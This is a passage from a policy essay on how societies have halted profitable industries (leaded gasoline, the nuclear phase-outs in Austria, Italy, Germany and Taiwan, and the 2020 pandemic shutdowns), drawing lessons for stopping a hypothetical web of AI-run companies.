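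The claim that lead in the body was natural rested on Kehoe's comparison of people who handled the additive with people who did not. He found lead in the blood of workers at GM's Dayton plant who did not handle it. Critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, so he went to a village in Mexico and found lead there too. But the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had compared exposed people with other exposed people, and he mistook the lead they all carried for a natural condition.

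Other researchers had little money to check this and no encouragement from the industry. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning. Lead companies offered to fund his research and threatened to sue him when he refused, and his work stopped. The AI-run companies Critch describes avoid being halted because nobody can make a case for harm while their goods are cheap. Leaded gasoline was also cheap, but it was further protected because the people who profited from it decided what would count as proof of harm.

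### What Patterson and Needleman measured

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to find the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of the two in a meteorite show how old it is. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, where he could measure much smaller amounts of lead than anyone before him.

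This gave him the uncontaminated comparison that Kehoe lacked. He measured lead in dated layers of Greenland ice, in tuna from deep in the Pacific and in mummies buried before the Iron Age. He concluded that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. In a 1965 paper, he argued that the level Kehoe called "normal" was only typical of modern people.

Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it as "an example of how wrong one can be". Visitors from Ethyl offered Patterson research money, which he turned down. He then lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university tried to have him dismissed. The evidence for the visit and the attempted dismissal is a letter Patterson wrote to Needleman decades later. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe said he was certain that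 leaded gasoline was harmless because "I have more experience in this field than anyone else alive." When the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel on airborne lead in 1970, it left Patterson out and had employees of DuPont and Ethyl help with the report.

Patterson had shown that people carried high levels of lead, but not that it harmed them. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, supplied much of the evidence that it did. Blood lead mainly reflects recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 primary-school children. Those with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for family background and other differences.

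In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and advisers to the EPA dismissed the charge. Another investigation, begun in 1991 at the suggestion of a law firm that represented Ethyl, also cleared him. The industry did not change its public position. The Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline* quotes Jerome Cole of the Lead Industries Association, who saw "no persuasive evidence" that low-level exposure affected intelligence.

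Both scientists were right, but the attacks still influenced which evidence regulators used. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the first American rule to limit lead to protect health, explain in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) why they avoided relying on Patterson. They thought he was probably correct, but his findings were hard to translate into a limit for gasoline. The industry had also challenged him so publicly that they feared losing the whole rule if a court rejected his work.

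### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of new cars by 90% within about six years. They chose the catalytic converter, a chamber in the exhaust system in which a platinum surface turns these gases into less harmful ones. Because lead ruins the platinum, GM now needed to get rid of the leaded gasoline it had brought to market. It had been working on converters since the late 1950s and had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

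In January 1973 the EPA ordered all but the smallest filling stations to offer an unleaded grade by July 1974, and forbade filling stations and their staff to put leaded fuel into a car with a converter. Oil companies sued. In *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld almost all of the order, noting that making gasoline without lead was "neither difficult nor very expensive". The main difficulty was cleaning out pipes and tanks that had carried leaded fuel for decades.

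The case that lead ruined catalytic converters could be made without settling the dispute over lead in children's blood. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975) observed that lead "indisputably" disabled the converter, while on its health effects there was "little agreement on anything". Kehoe's forty years of data did not help the lead industry here, because anyone could run a converter on leaded fuel and watch it fail. The damage also hurt the American car industry.

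The converter rule protected only new cars, though, and refiners could still put as much lead as they liked into fuel for old ones. Bridbord and Hanson's rule, which the EPA issued in November 1973, covered all gasoline. It required refiners to cut the average lead content in steps over five years, from more than 2 grams per gallon to 0.5. The EPA (1973) estimated the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

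Much of the government opposed the proposal. The federal health department doubted that exhaust lead hurt anyone and worried about drawing attention away from lead paint, which was poisoning children in old housing. The Arab oil embargo had just begun, and replacing the lead would take slightly more crude oil. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a better-paid job. The EPA sent him alone to defend the proposal before senior officials from other departments, and he later learned that this was because his superiors expected him to lose.

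### Risk or proof

Ethyl, DuPont and other companies challenged the health rule in court. The case depended on the meaning of "will endanger" in the Clean Air Act, which let the EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions would endanger public health. The companies argued that the phrase required proof that lead from gasoline alone caused actual harm. The EPA read it to mean a significant risk of harm, and considered lead from exhaust together with the lead people already took in from food and paint.

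Two of the first three judges to hear the case agreed with the companies. These two examined the EPA's studies one at a time and found each inadequate. One study found that people in New Jersey who lived near a highway had more lead in their blood than those who lived farther away, but the judges called this "purely a statistical correlation". Judge Skelly Wright, dissenting, replied that the tobacco industry had dismissed the link between smoking and lung cancer in the same way. He thought the court should weigh the studies together, even if none was conclusive alone.

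The full court reheard the case and in March 1976 upheld the rule by five votes to four. Wright wrote the opinion this time. He argued in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law against danger has to allow action before the damage is done. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976), the dissenters held that the only convincing evidence of future harm was harm that had already occurred. By their standard the EPA would have had to wait, probably for years. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

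The health rule mattered even though converters were already driving lead off the market, which was the additive makers' reason for calling the rule unnecessary in the early 1980s. In March 1975 the head of the EPA said the agency would not have approved converters if it had known how much sulphuric acid mist they gave off, and for a while it seemed possible that carmakers would go back to engines that ran on leaded fuel. The health rule would have applied to those engines too. It also sped up the decline in lead use. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimate that limits on refineries produced 36% of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988. By 1981 lead use had fallen to a level that replacing old cars alone would not have achieved until about 1987.

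### Trading the right to use lead

The limits took full effect only in October 1979, after several postponements. Soon afterwards the Reagan administration considered relaxing them to help small refineries, whose old equipment made it expensive to raise octane without lead. Health officials objected, and so did some large refiners, which had already bought the equipment to use less lead and did not want their smaller competitors excused. In 1982 the EPA instead tightened the limit to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline and let refineries trade the right to add lead.

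Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter and use 1.5 grams of lead per gallon. The limit of 1.1 grams requires each to remove 40 million grams. One has modern equipment and can replace lead for half a cent per gram, so it pays $200,000. The other is old and spends 2 cents per gram, or $800,000. Together they pay $1 million.

If they can trade, the modern refinery removes all 80 million grams for $400,000, and the old one changes nothing. Average lead content is still 1.1 grams. The old refinery buys credits for the 40 million grams it uses above its limit. At 1 cent a gram, the credits cost $400,000, which is half what it would have paid to comply by itself and covers everything the modern refinery spent. Together, the two refineries remove the same amount of lead as they would without trading, for $600,000 less.

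In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save credits for later. It was about to cut the limit to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon in July and 0.1 the following January, and many refineries could not install new equipment that quickly. A refinery that used 0.3 grams per gallon in the autumn of 1985 could bank the other 0.2 and exceed the new limit for a time in 1986 or 1987. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had expected. This brought some of the reduction forward, and the EPA could set a deadline two years earlier than the one it had first studied.

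Newell and Rogers report that the share of lead traded rose from about 7% in 1983 to over half in 1987. They credit trading and banking with saving hundreds of millions of dollars. The savings figure is approximate because the EPA never collected credit prices and researchers had to rely on anecdotes.

Trading also made cheating easier. The limit was a ratio of lead to gasoline, so anyone who mixed alcohol into leaded fuel lowered the ratio and earned credits to sell. The EPA had planned to monitor about 250 refineries, but by early 1985 some 300 alcohol blenders, mainly large service stations, were reporting trades, and a year later there were twice as many. Many of the blenders' reports were full of mistakes, and some sellers claimed credits for gasoline that did not exist. A false credit could pass through several owners before inspectors noticed, and by then the original seller might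 have vanished. Once the EPA began to audit companies it suspected, it proposed more than $54 million in penalties in 1987 alone.

### What the cuts were worth

The EPA published a cost-benefit analysis with its 1985 decision. For 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars, it estimated:

| Effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in middle-aged men | 5,897 |
| Less car maintenance and better fuel economy | 1,101 |
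| Children's medical care and remedial schooling | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining costs | 608 |

The benefits are almost thirteen times the cost, or about three times without the blood-pressure estimate, which rested on recent studies. The benefits to children alone are slightly less than the cost, although Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, emphasized the 172,000 children whom the new limit would protect in 1986. The EPA counted only the cost of their treatment and extra teaching, and assigned no dollar value to lower IQ. Its estimate of the savings on mufflers and spark plugs was larger than its estimate of the benefits to children.

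According to the EPA (1985), 16% of vehicles that needed unleaded gasoline were running on leaded, which usually cost a few cents less. Part of the benefit of leaving so little lead in leaded gasoline was that using it in these vehicles would do less damage.

The average blood lead level in young American children fell from about 16 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 in the 1990s. Food and paint also contained less lead by then, so gasoline does not account for all of the fall. But between 1976 and 1980 blood lead fell in parallel with the amount of lead in gasoline, and researchers have since found the same relationship on six continents.

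The fall in children's blood lead also let scientists discover that levels once considered safe were harmful. Before the phase-out, nearly every American child had more than 10 micrograms per deciliter, so there was no group with less to compare them with. The government had to act on incomplete evidence before scientists could make that comparison.

In 1990 Congress banned lead in fuel for road vehicles, starting in 1996. By 1995 leaded fuel made up 0.6% of gasoline sales, according to the EPA (1996). The ban exempted aircraft, and in 2026 most small piston-engined planes still burn leaded fuel. The EPA formally found in 2023 that their emissions endanger public health. But a 2024 law requires most airports that sold leaded fuel to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an approved unleaded replacement sooner.

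### Sales abroad

The additive makers made up for some of their lost sales with sales in poorer countries. When *The Nation* investigated the trade in 2000, the largest producer was Octel, a British company, which sold the additive alongside Ethyl. Both companies expected every government to ban it eventually and planned to keep selling it until then. Some countries were using more lead per gallon than had been usual in the West. Venezuela's state oil company sold only leaded gasoline until 1999, and one study there found that 63% of newborns had blood lead levels above the safe limit in American guidelines.

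Octel later changed its name to Innospec. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive.

The World Bank had recommended a worldwide phase-out in 1996, estimating that the savings in health care would be more than ten times the cost. In 2001, 25 African countries agreed to a plan to remove lead from their gasoline. In 2002, according to NRDC's *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*, the United Nations joined governments, companies and environmental groups in a partnership that began in sub-Saharan Africa and then worked through the remaining countries. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars, in August 2021 (Kovarik's *A century of tragedy*, 2021), almost a hundred years after Midgley's discovery and 25 years after the American ban.

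### The seven questions

1. Was the harm shown? Yes, but very late, and mostly by scientists whom the industry did not pay. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned the public through the newspapers in October 1924, and Congress passed the ban in 1990. The lag was therefore 66 years, against 16 for CFCs. Even the first binding limit took 49.

2. Was there a replacement? There was one before leaded gasoline went on sale. In the final cuts, refiners made up about 40% of the missing octane by rearranging the molecules in gasoline, and most of the rest with other refinery processes and additives. One of these additives, MTBE, later got into groundwater, and California banned it.

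3. Did part of the industry gain? Carmakers needed unleaded fuel to sell their cars, and refiners with modern equipment had credits to sell. The additive makers had nothing to gain. DuPont, which changed sides on CFCs once it expected to profit from the substitutes, went to court to keep lead in gasoline.

4. Who could give and enforce the order? Until 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from pollution. After that the EPA did, and it could check refiners' reports of lead use against the additive makers' sales.

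5. Were the losers paid or outvoted? The additive makers lost by one vote in the appeals court and received no compensation. Small refineries got extra time and looser limits. The industry had warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, and Bridbord and Hanson know of only one that blamed the lead rules. Newell and Rogers think the rules helped to finish off many very small ones, together with the loss of other government favours.

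6. Were producers abroad bound? No treaty covered them, but importers had to meet the same limits as American refineries, so foreign gasoline had no advantage in the United States. Nothing stopped the additive makers from selling elsewhere.

7. Did the industry need people who could refuse to cooperate? It needed scientists to vouch for its product. Henderson turned down GM's offer to study the additive because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow, and Patterson turned down Ethyl's money. Kehoe's acceptance was enough to keep the product on sale for decades.

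## Giving up an industry by vote or decree: nuclear power

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine that generates electricity. It gives off almost no smoke or carbon dioxide. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites estimates that nuclear power causes 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 3 for natural gas and 25 for coal. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 300,000 German households use in a year.

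Scientists eventually showed that CFCs and leaded gasoline did harm, but nobody has shown that nuclear power does more harm than the fuels that usually replace it, and these figures suggest it does less. Austria, Italy, Germany and Taiwan still gave it up, while France went on getting about 70% of its electricity from it. In Critch's story, the AI-run companies survive partly because nobody can make a case against them, but these four countries stopped an industry without ever settling whether it was more harmful than the alternatives.

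### Austria's unopened plant

In the 1970s Austria built its first nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, with a capacity of about 0.7 gigawatts (GW), compared with a little over 1 GW for a typical large reactor. By 1978 the plant was ready to start, but a protest movement had formed against it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat who wanted to open it, called a referendum and hinted that he would resign if he lost. That gave conservatives a reason to vote no even if they didn't oppose nuclear power.

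On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election.

No accident prompted Austria's decision, which came less than five months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and more than seven years before Chernobyl. It was the easiest of the four decisions, because no household had ever used Zwentendorf's electricity. Austria lost a finished plant and the money spent on it. Dams supplied most of the country's power, and the utilities later built a coal plant nearby that used the transmission lines meant for Zwentendorf.

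### Italy votes twice

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout over much of Europe. In November 1987 Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, such as whether the national government could overrule a town that refused to host a plant. None proposed closing a reactor. The anti-nuclear side won 70% to 80% of the vote on each, and politicians took this as a rejection of the whole industry. By 1990 Italy had shut all four of its plants, which had a combined capacity of about 1.4 GW. It replaced part of the lost power with imported electricity, much of it from French reactors.

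A government elected in 2008 put the cost of this decision at more than €50 billion, but it wanted to build new reactors, so it had a reason to give a high figure. In June 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of voters rejected its plan in a referendum.

### Germany changes its mind

Germany had far more to lose, because its reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity before 2011. Opposition began in the 1970s with protests against a planned plant at Wyhl, in the southwest, and grew into national organizations and the Green Party. The Greens entered government with the Social Democrats in 1998. The coalition negotiated a phase-out with the utilities in 2000, and parliament made it law in 2002.

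The law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce, rather than a closing date. A reactor had to close once it had used up its allowance, but owners could transfer allowances from old reactors to newer ones. At normal rates of use, the last reactor would have closed in about 2022.

Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition, which took office in 2009, wanted to extend the use of nuclear power as a "bridging technology". In December 2010 it gave the reactors extra allowances worth an average of 12 more years each. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami hit the Fukushima plant, and three reactor cores melted. About 250,000 Germans demonstrated over the following weeks. Merkel suspended the extension almost at once and had eight older reactors taken offline. Later in March her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost six decades, to a coalition led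 by the Greens. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 for a law that cancelled the extension and set a closing date for every reactor, and most of those who voted against it wanted a faster exit.

The eight reactors, with 8.4 GW of capacity, never reopened. Three more, with 4 GW, closed between 2015 and 2019. Of the last six, with 8.1 GW, three closed at the end of 2021. The other three were due to close a year later, but the government kept them running until April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies. In all, Germany gave up 17 reactors and 20.5 GW.

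### What Germany owed the utilities

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall, three of the four companies that owned the reactors, went to court. The fourth, EnBW, did not. The state of Baden-Württemberg, by then under a Green premier, owned 45% of EnBW, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*.

The three companies argued that the 2011 law expropriated them. In December 2016 Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, mostly disagreed. The court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) explains that an expropriation requires somebody to acquire the property, and the state had not acquired any reactors, only limited what their owners could do with them. Parliament may do that if it strikes a fair balance, and it has a lot of freedom with something as hazardous as a nuclear plant. It could take back the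 12 extra years without paying for them because they had been a political gift and the companies had held them for only a few months.

The court still found that the companies had a right to compensation for two kinds of loss. The first was allowances that two of the companies could no longer use up before the new closing dates. The companies had received these allowances in 2002 as compensation for giving up unlimited operation. The second was money that owners had invested in their plants between December 2010 and March 2011, when parliament had just encouraged them to expect longer operating lives for the plants.

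The German court's view of evidence may be the most important part of the judgment for other industries. The court accepted parliament's reaction to Fukushima even though the accident produced "no new finding as to dangers". It reasoned that whether to tolerate a high-risk technology is partly a political question, so an event can count even if it changes only public awareness of a risk. The court did not require new evidence, whereas the American makers of lead additives had insisted on proof of actual harm and lost by one vote.

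Parliament offered up to €1 billion in 2018. The Federal Constitutional Court found in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that parliament had still not done what the court had ordered. The government settled in March 2021. According to Clean Energy Wire, Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, and the companies dropped their lawsuits. The environmental group BUND thought this was far too much. Greentech Media noted that Vattenfall had reportedly been seeking almost €4.7 billion in international arbitration.

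The total, about €2.4 billion, was less than the reactors' owners lost in two years. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that the closures cut operating profits from nuclear power by $1.6 billion a year. They suggest that the companies did not fight harder because longer reactor lives would have come with a tax on nuclear fuel, which would have taken much of the gain, and because the same four companies owned many coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors had closed.

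### What replaced the reactors

Jarvis and his colleagues estimated what the closures cost everyone else by modeling how Germany's other power plants would have operated if the reactors had stayed open.

They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on hourly records of each large plant's electricity output from 2015 to 2017. The model predicted a plant's output from electricity demand, the weather, fuel prices and the plant's characteristics. To include trade, they treated each border connection as another plant, with negative output when Germany exported power. On records held back from training, the model accounted for 93% of the variation in how heavily plants ran over a year.

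They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017, once with actual conditions and once assuming that the closed reactors had kept running at 80% of capacity on average, which left less for the other plants to supply. The eight reactors that closed in 2011 would have supplied about 6.7 GW at that rate. So for an hour when the other plants had to supply 50 GW, they used the second run to predict what each plant would do if the total were only 43.3 GW. The difference between the runs is the effect of the closures.

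Nuclear output was 53.2 TWh a year lower because of the phase-out. Plants burning hard coal produced 28.5 TWh more and gas plants 8.3 TWh more, and net imports rose by 10.2 TWh. Most of the remainder came from lignite, a soft and dirty brown coal. Wholesale electricity prices were 3.9% higher. In billions of 2017 dollars a year, the costs and benefits were:

| Effect | Cost |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
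| Carbon dioxide emissions | 1.8 |
| Higher operating and import costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less risk of accidents and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 12.2 |

The largest part of the estimated loss is about 1,100 extra deaths a year, each valued at $7.9 million. If each death is valued at $3 million, the lowest figure Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha found for Germany, the total loss falls to $6.4 billion. When they estimated the deaths from air-quality monitors near the power plants instead, the damage from those deaths was $4.3 billion, about half their main estimate. The journal version of their paper (2022) gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year for the total. The size of the loss is quite uncertain, but they found a loss under every assumption they tried, including a tenfold increase in the cost of accidents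 and waste.

They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to pay for itself. Closing the reactors about a decade early costs $12 billion a year, or some $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimates of Fukushima's cost are around $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even if it prevented a one-in-three chance of a comparable accident in Germany. One study they cite puts the chance of such an accident somewhere in the world at 50% every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so even with the 60-year figure, the chance of an accident there over 21 years comes to about 1%.

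Critics, including the American security think tank CNAS (2025), also say the phase-out made Germany rely more on Russian fossil fuels. It probably did, but gas replaced only about a sixth of the lost nuclear power in the years that Jarvis and his co-authors studied. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, puts the death toll at 24,000 by March 2026, which implies a higher yearly toll than the economists found.

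### The case for the exit

The best defense of the phase-out draws on events before 2010. The government that negotiated the exit in 2000 also passed a law guaranteeing a good price to anyone who sold wind or solar power. Much of the support for that law came from the anti-nuclear movement, and Germany's early orders then helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. On this view, the exit and the growth of renewables were a single political bargain, so a model that removes only the closures leaves out what Germany got in return. Defenders can also point out that coal caused the deaths, and that the government could have closed the coal plants first.

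Jarvis and his co-authors tested a narrow form of this argument. After Fukushima, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% of electricity to 35%. If the phase-out caused that increase, its yearly cost falls from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. They did not test the broader argument about the bargain of 2000. That argument may well be right, but it is a weak defence of parliament's decision in 2011, because by then the guaranteed prices were in place and the government that had just extended the reactors' lives was still planning to reach 30%.

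Defenders can also point out that German coal power declined in 2023 and 2024, after the last reactors closed. It would presumably have declined further if those reactors had kept running.

Another reply is that a catastrophe shouldn't be judged by averages. A country may reasonably pay a lot to avoid a small chance of losing a region for decades, just as people buy insurance that costs more than they can expect to get back. The break-even figure shows how much caution it would take to justify the phase-out this way, and Jarvis and his co-authors consider that level extreme. Still, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey.

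### Taiwan leaves, then votes to return

Taiwan has no neighbour to import electricity from. The Democratic Progressive Party, which had long opposed nuclear power, came to power in 2016 promising to end it by 2025. The island's six reactors, with about 5 GW of capacity, would close as their 40-year licences ran out. The party planned to generate half of Taiwan's electricity from imported liquefied natural gas, 30% from coal and 20% from renewables. The state owned the power company, so there was no private utility to compensate.

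Taiwan's voters struck the nuclear phase-out from the electricity law in a referendum in November 2018, but the government ruled out extending reactor licences and let them expire. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025. A few days earlier, the opposition, which controlled the legislature, had changed the law to let reactors run for 60 years.

In August 2025 Taiwan voted on restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant. About three-quarters of voters were in favour, but the referendum failed because they numbered only 4.3 million, and passing requires the support of a quarter of the electorate, about 5 million. The opposition tried again on 28 November 2026, with a question about abolishing the whole "nuclear-free homeland" policy. This referendum passed by 7.43 million votes to 4.56 million, according to the preliminary result in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of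 return to nuclear energy* (2026). Support was lower than in 2025, at 62%, but the vote was held on the same day as local elections and turnout was 62.79%, more than double that of 2025, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026).

The opposition argued that Taiwan's chip factories and AI industry needed a steady supply of power. Wu (2026), in *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, quotes a political scientist who saw hardly any public debate and thought the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, had raised the issue to bring its supporters to the polls. The result does not by itself restart any nuclear plant. The cabinet first insists on assured safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus. Wu reports that Maanshan could be running again in two years.

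### Other countries that turned back

Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. The government has since stopped the dismantling of reactors and wants to buy all seven from their operator, Engie. Critics quoted in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft* consider the plan unsafe and far too expensive. The government and Engie disagree about the price and have given themselves until 12 December 2026 to reach an outline deal, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

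In June 2026 the Swiss parliament lifted a ban on new nuclear plants that had followed a 2017 referendum. Opponents immediately announced a campaign to force another referendum (Blackburn, *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*, 2026). In September, Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that allows new reactors (nuclear-news, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). In Spain, where reactors supply about a fifth of the electricity, conservative parties that favour nuclear power won the election in late November. According to Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), this ends the Spanish phase-out and leaves Germany as the big open question.

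The alternatives to nuclear power had become less attractive to these countries, though none had discovered that reactors were safer than it once believed. Gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and governments now wanted carbon-free electricity that did not depend on foreign suppliers. Belgium's energy minister gave much the same reasons in The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance* (2026), and added industrial competitiveness. Fifteen of the European Union's 27 members now belong to the alliance, which promotes nuclear power.

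How quickly a country can return to nuclear power depends on how much of the industry remains. Taiwan still has a plant it closed last year. Italy closed its plants by 1990, and new ones are years away even with the law in force. A political majority can disappear in one election, so a decision to abandon nuclear power becomes hard to reverse only once the plants have decayed and their staff have found other work.

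### Stopping the wrong industry

The German case counts against the idea that a society will never give up something profitable and useful. Germany accepted a loss that Jarvis and his co-authors put at $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 extra deaths, and most Germans approved. But $12 billion was about a third of one per cent of the country's annual output, and Germany still had enough electricity because coal plants, gas plants and neighbouring countries had power to spare. No country that left nuclear power was in anything like the position Critch imagines, where people depend on AI-run companies for food and have no other supplier.

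If the economists are right, Germany also stopped the wrong industry. It closed reactors that had killed hardly anyone and burned more coal, which kills people every year. One explanation, from Deschenes (2022) in *Out of phase*, is that a nuclear accident is easy to see and to trace to a reactor, while deaths from air pollution are scattered through the population and no doctor can trace a particular one to a particular power station. Germany closed eight reactors within days in response to Fukushima, which has one officially confirmed death from radiation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also finds that memorable incidents have had a long influence on medical research.

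This is a reason to doubt that public alarm would stop the production web. Its companies slowly use up farmland and drinking water, so the harm is gradual, like that from coal smoke, rather than sudden, like a meltdown. One spectacular accident might lead a government to close AI-run firms that do little harm, while more damaging ones keep operating because nobody can identify a specific victim.

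### The seven questions

1. Was the harm shown? Accidents had shown that reactors could do great damage, but not that the industry did more harm than its replacements. With no agreed finding, the lag has no clear starting point. The German protests began more than 25 years before the law of 2002. After Fukushima, the order to take eight reactors offline took four days.

2. Was there a replacement? Yes, in all four countries, although it was often coal or gas. It was weakest in Taiwan, which has to import its fuel by sea.

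3. Did part of the industry gain? In Germany the owners of coal plants did, and they included the companies that were losing their reactors. Operating profits rose by an estimated 17% at lignite plants and 64% at hard-coal plants.

4. Who could give and enforce the order? National governments could. A reactor is too large to hide and cannot run legally without a licence, so enforcement was hardly an issue.

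5. Were the losers paid or outvoted? In Germany both happened. The Constitutional Court decided which losses called for compensation, and the government and the companies then agreed on the amounts. The payment was tiny, relative to the economy, beside what Britain paid its slave owners in the 1830s. Nobody compensated the people who breathed the extra smoke.

6. Were producers abroad bound? No, and this made leaving easier. When American companies stopped making CFCs for spray cans, they lost sales to European ones. Germany and Italy could buy electricity from neighbours that kept their reactors, so they gave up the plants without giving up all of the power.

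7. Did the industry need people who could refuse to cooperate? It needed towns that would accept a plant and voters who would tolerate it. At Wyhl and Zwentendorf, local people and then a national majority refused before a reactor had produced any electricity. The engineers who ran working reactors did not refuse, and governments had to order those plants to close.

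## Suspending business in an emergency: the pandemic shutdowns of 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments across most of the world closed restaurants, shops, theatres and many factories within about a month to slow the spread of COVID-19. They meant the closures to be temporary. After Fukushima, Germany had taken eight reactors offline in four days, but that shutdown involved only one industry in one country.

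The pandemic shutdowns of 2020 came closer than any other case to a government stopping a working economy. How much they prove depends on how much of the stoppage governments caused and on what they left running.

### What stopped

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. According to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, California issued the first state-wide lockdown order in the United States on 19 March, and nearly all other states followed within two to three weeks. The orders varied a lot. Utah only asked people to stay at home, although Salt Lake City required it, and Arkansas issued no state-wide order.

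The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimated that by 1 April, 81% of the world's workers lived in countries that required or recommended closing workplaces (ILO, 2020). That figure includes countries with quite mild rules, but at the peak in April, 41% of the world's workers lived in countries that ordered all but essential workplaces to close, according to ILO (2021).

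From April to June 2020, people worked 18.2% fewer hours than at the end of 2019, a loss equal to 525 million full-time jobs. The loss for the whole year was 8.8%, about four times as large as in the financial crisis of 2009. World output fell by 2.7% in 2020 and grew by 6.6% in 2021, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). Output fell less than hours, probably in part because many of the lost hours were in poorer countries, where an hour of work produces less. Output fell far more in places that relied on tourism, dropping by a third in the Maldives and by more than half in Macao, which depends on its casinos.

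Airlines carried about 1.8 billion passengers in 2020, down from 4.5 billion in 2019. In April, air traffic was down by more than 90%. The big cruise lines stopped sailing from American ports on 13 March, after outbreaks on several ships, and the federal government made the stop compulsory a day later. No large cruise ship left an American port with paying passengers again until June 2021.

### What stayed open

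Farms, food shops, power stations, waterworks, hospitals and telephone networks kept going. In the United States, a federal agency published a list of essential workers on 19 March, and many states based their orders on it. Other governments drew up similar lists.

The lists of essential businesses differed in detail (Americans argued about gun shops and garden centres), but governments everywhere followed much the same principle of keeping open what people couldn't go without. Households could put off haircuts for three months, but they still needed food, hospitals needed electricity, and people working from home needed a network. Closing any of these services would have killed some of the people the shutdown was meant to protect.

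Governments could close one part of the economy in 2020 because another part kept supplying what people needed to live. No government tried to close the industries that supplied food, power or water. The AI-run companies in Critch's production web end up supplying people's basic needs, so many of them would have been classed as essential.

### Fear or law

Many people stayed at home before anyone ordered them to. If an order arrived in the same week as the first local deaths, a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole loss of customers to the order, even if some stayed away because of the deaths. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) uses location records from almost 45 million American mobile phones to try to separate the two effects. The records show how many customers visited each of 2.25 million businesses every week from 1 March to 16 May.

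They compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but on opposite sides of a state or county border. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the Mississippi in Iowa, were not. People on both banks watched the same local news and presumably had much the same fear of infection, so any difference in how their shops fared should come mainly from the order.

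In simplified form, their equation for a business in a given week is:

ln(visits) = business + area and week + β × order + δ × deaths

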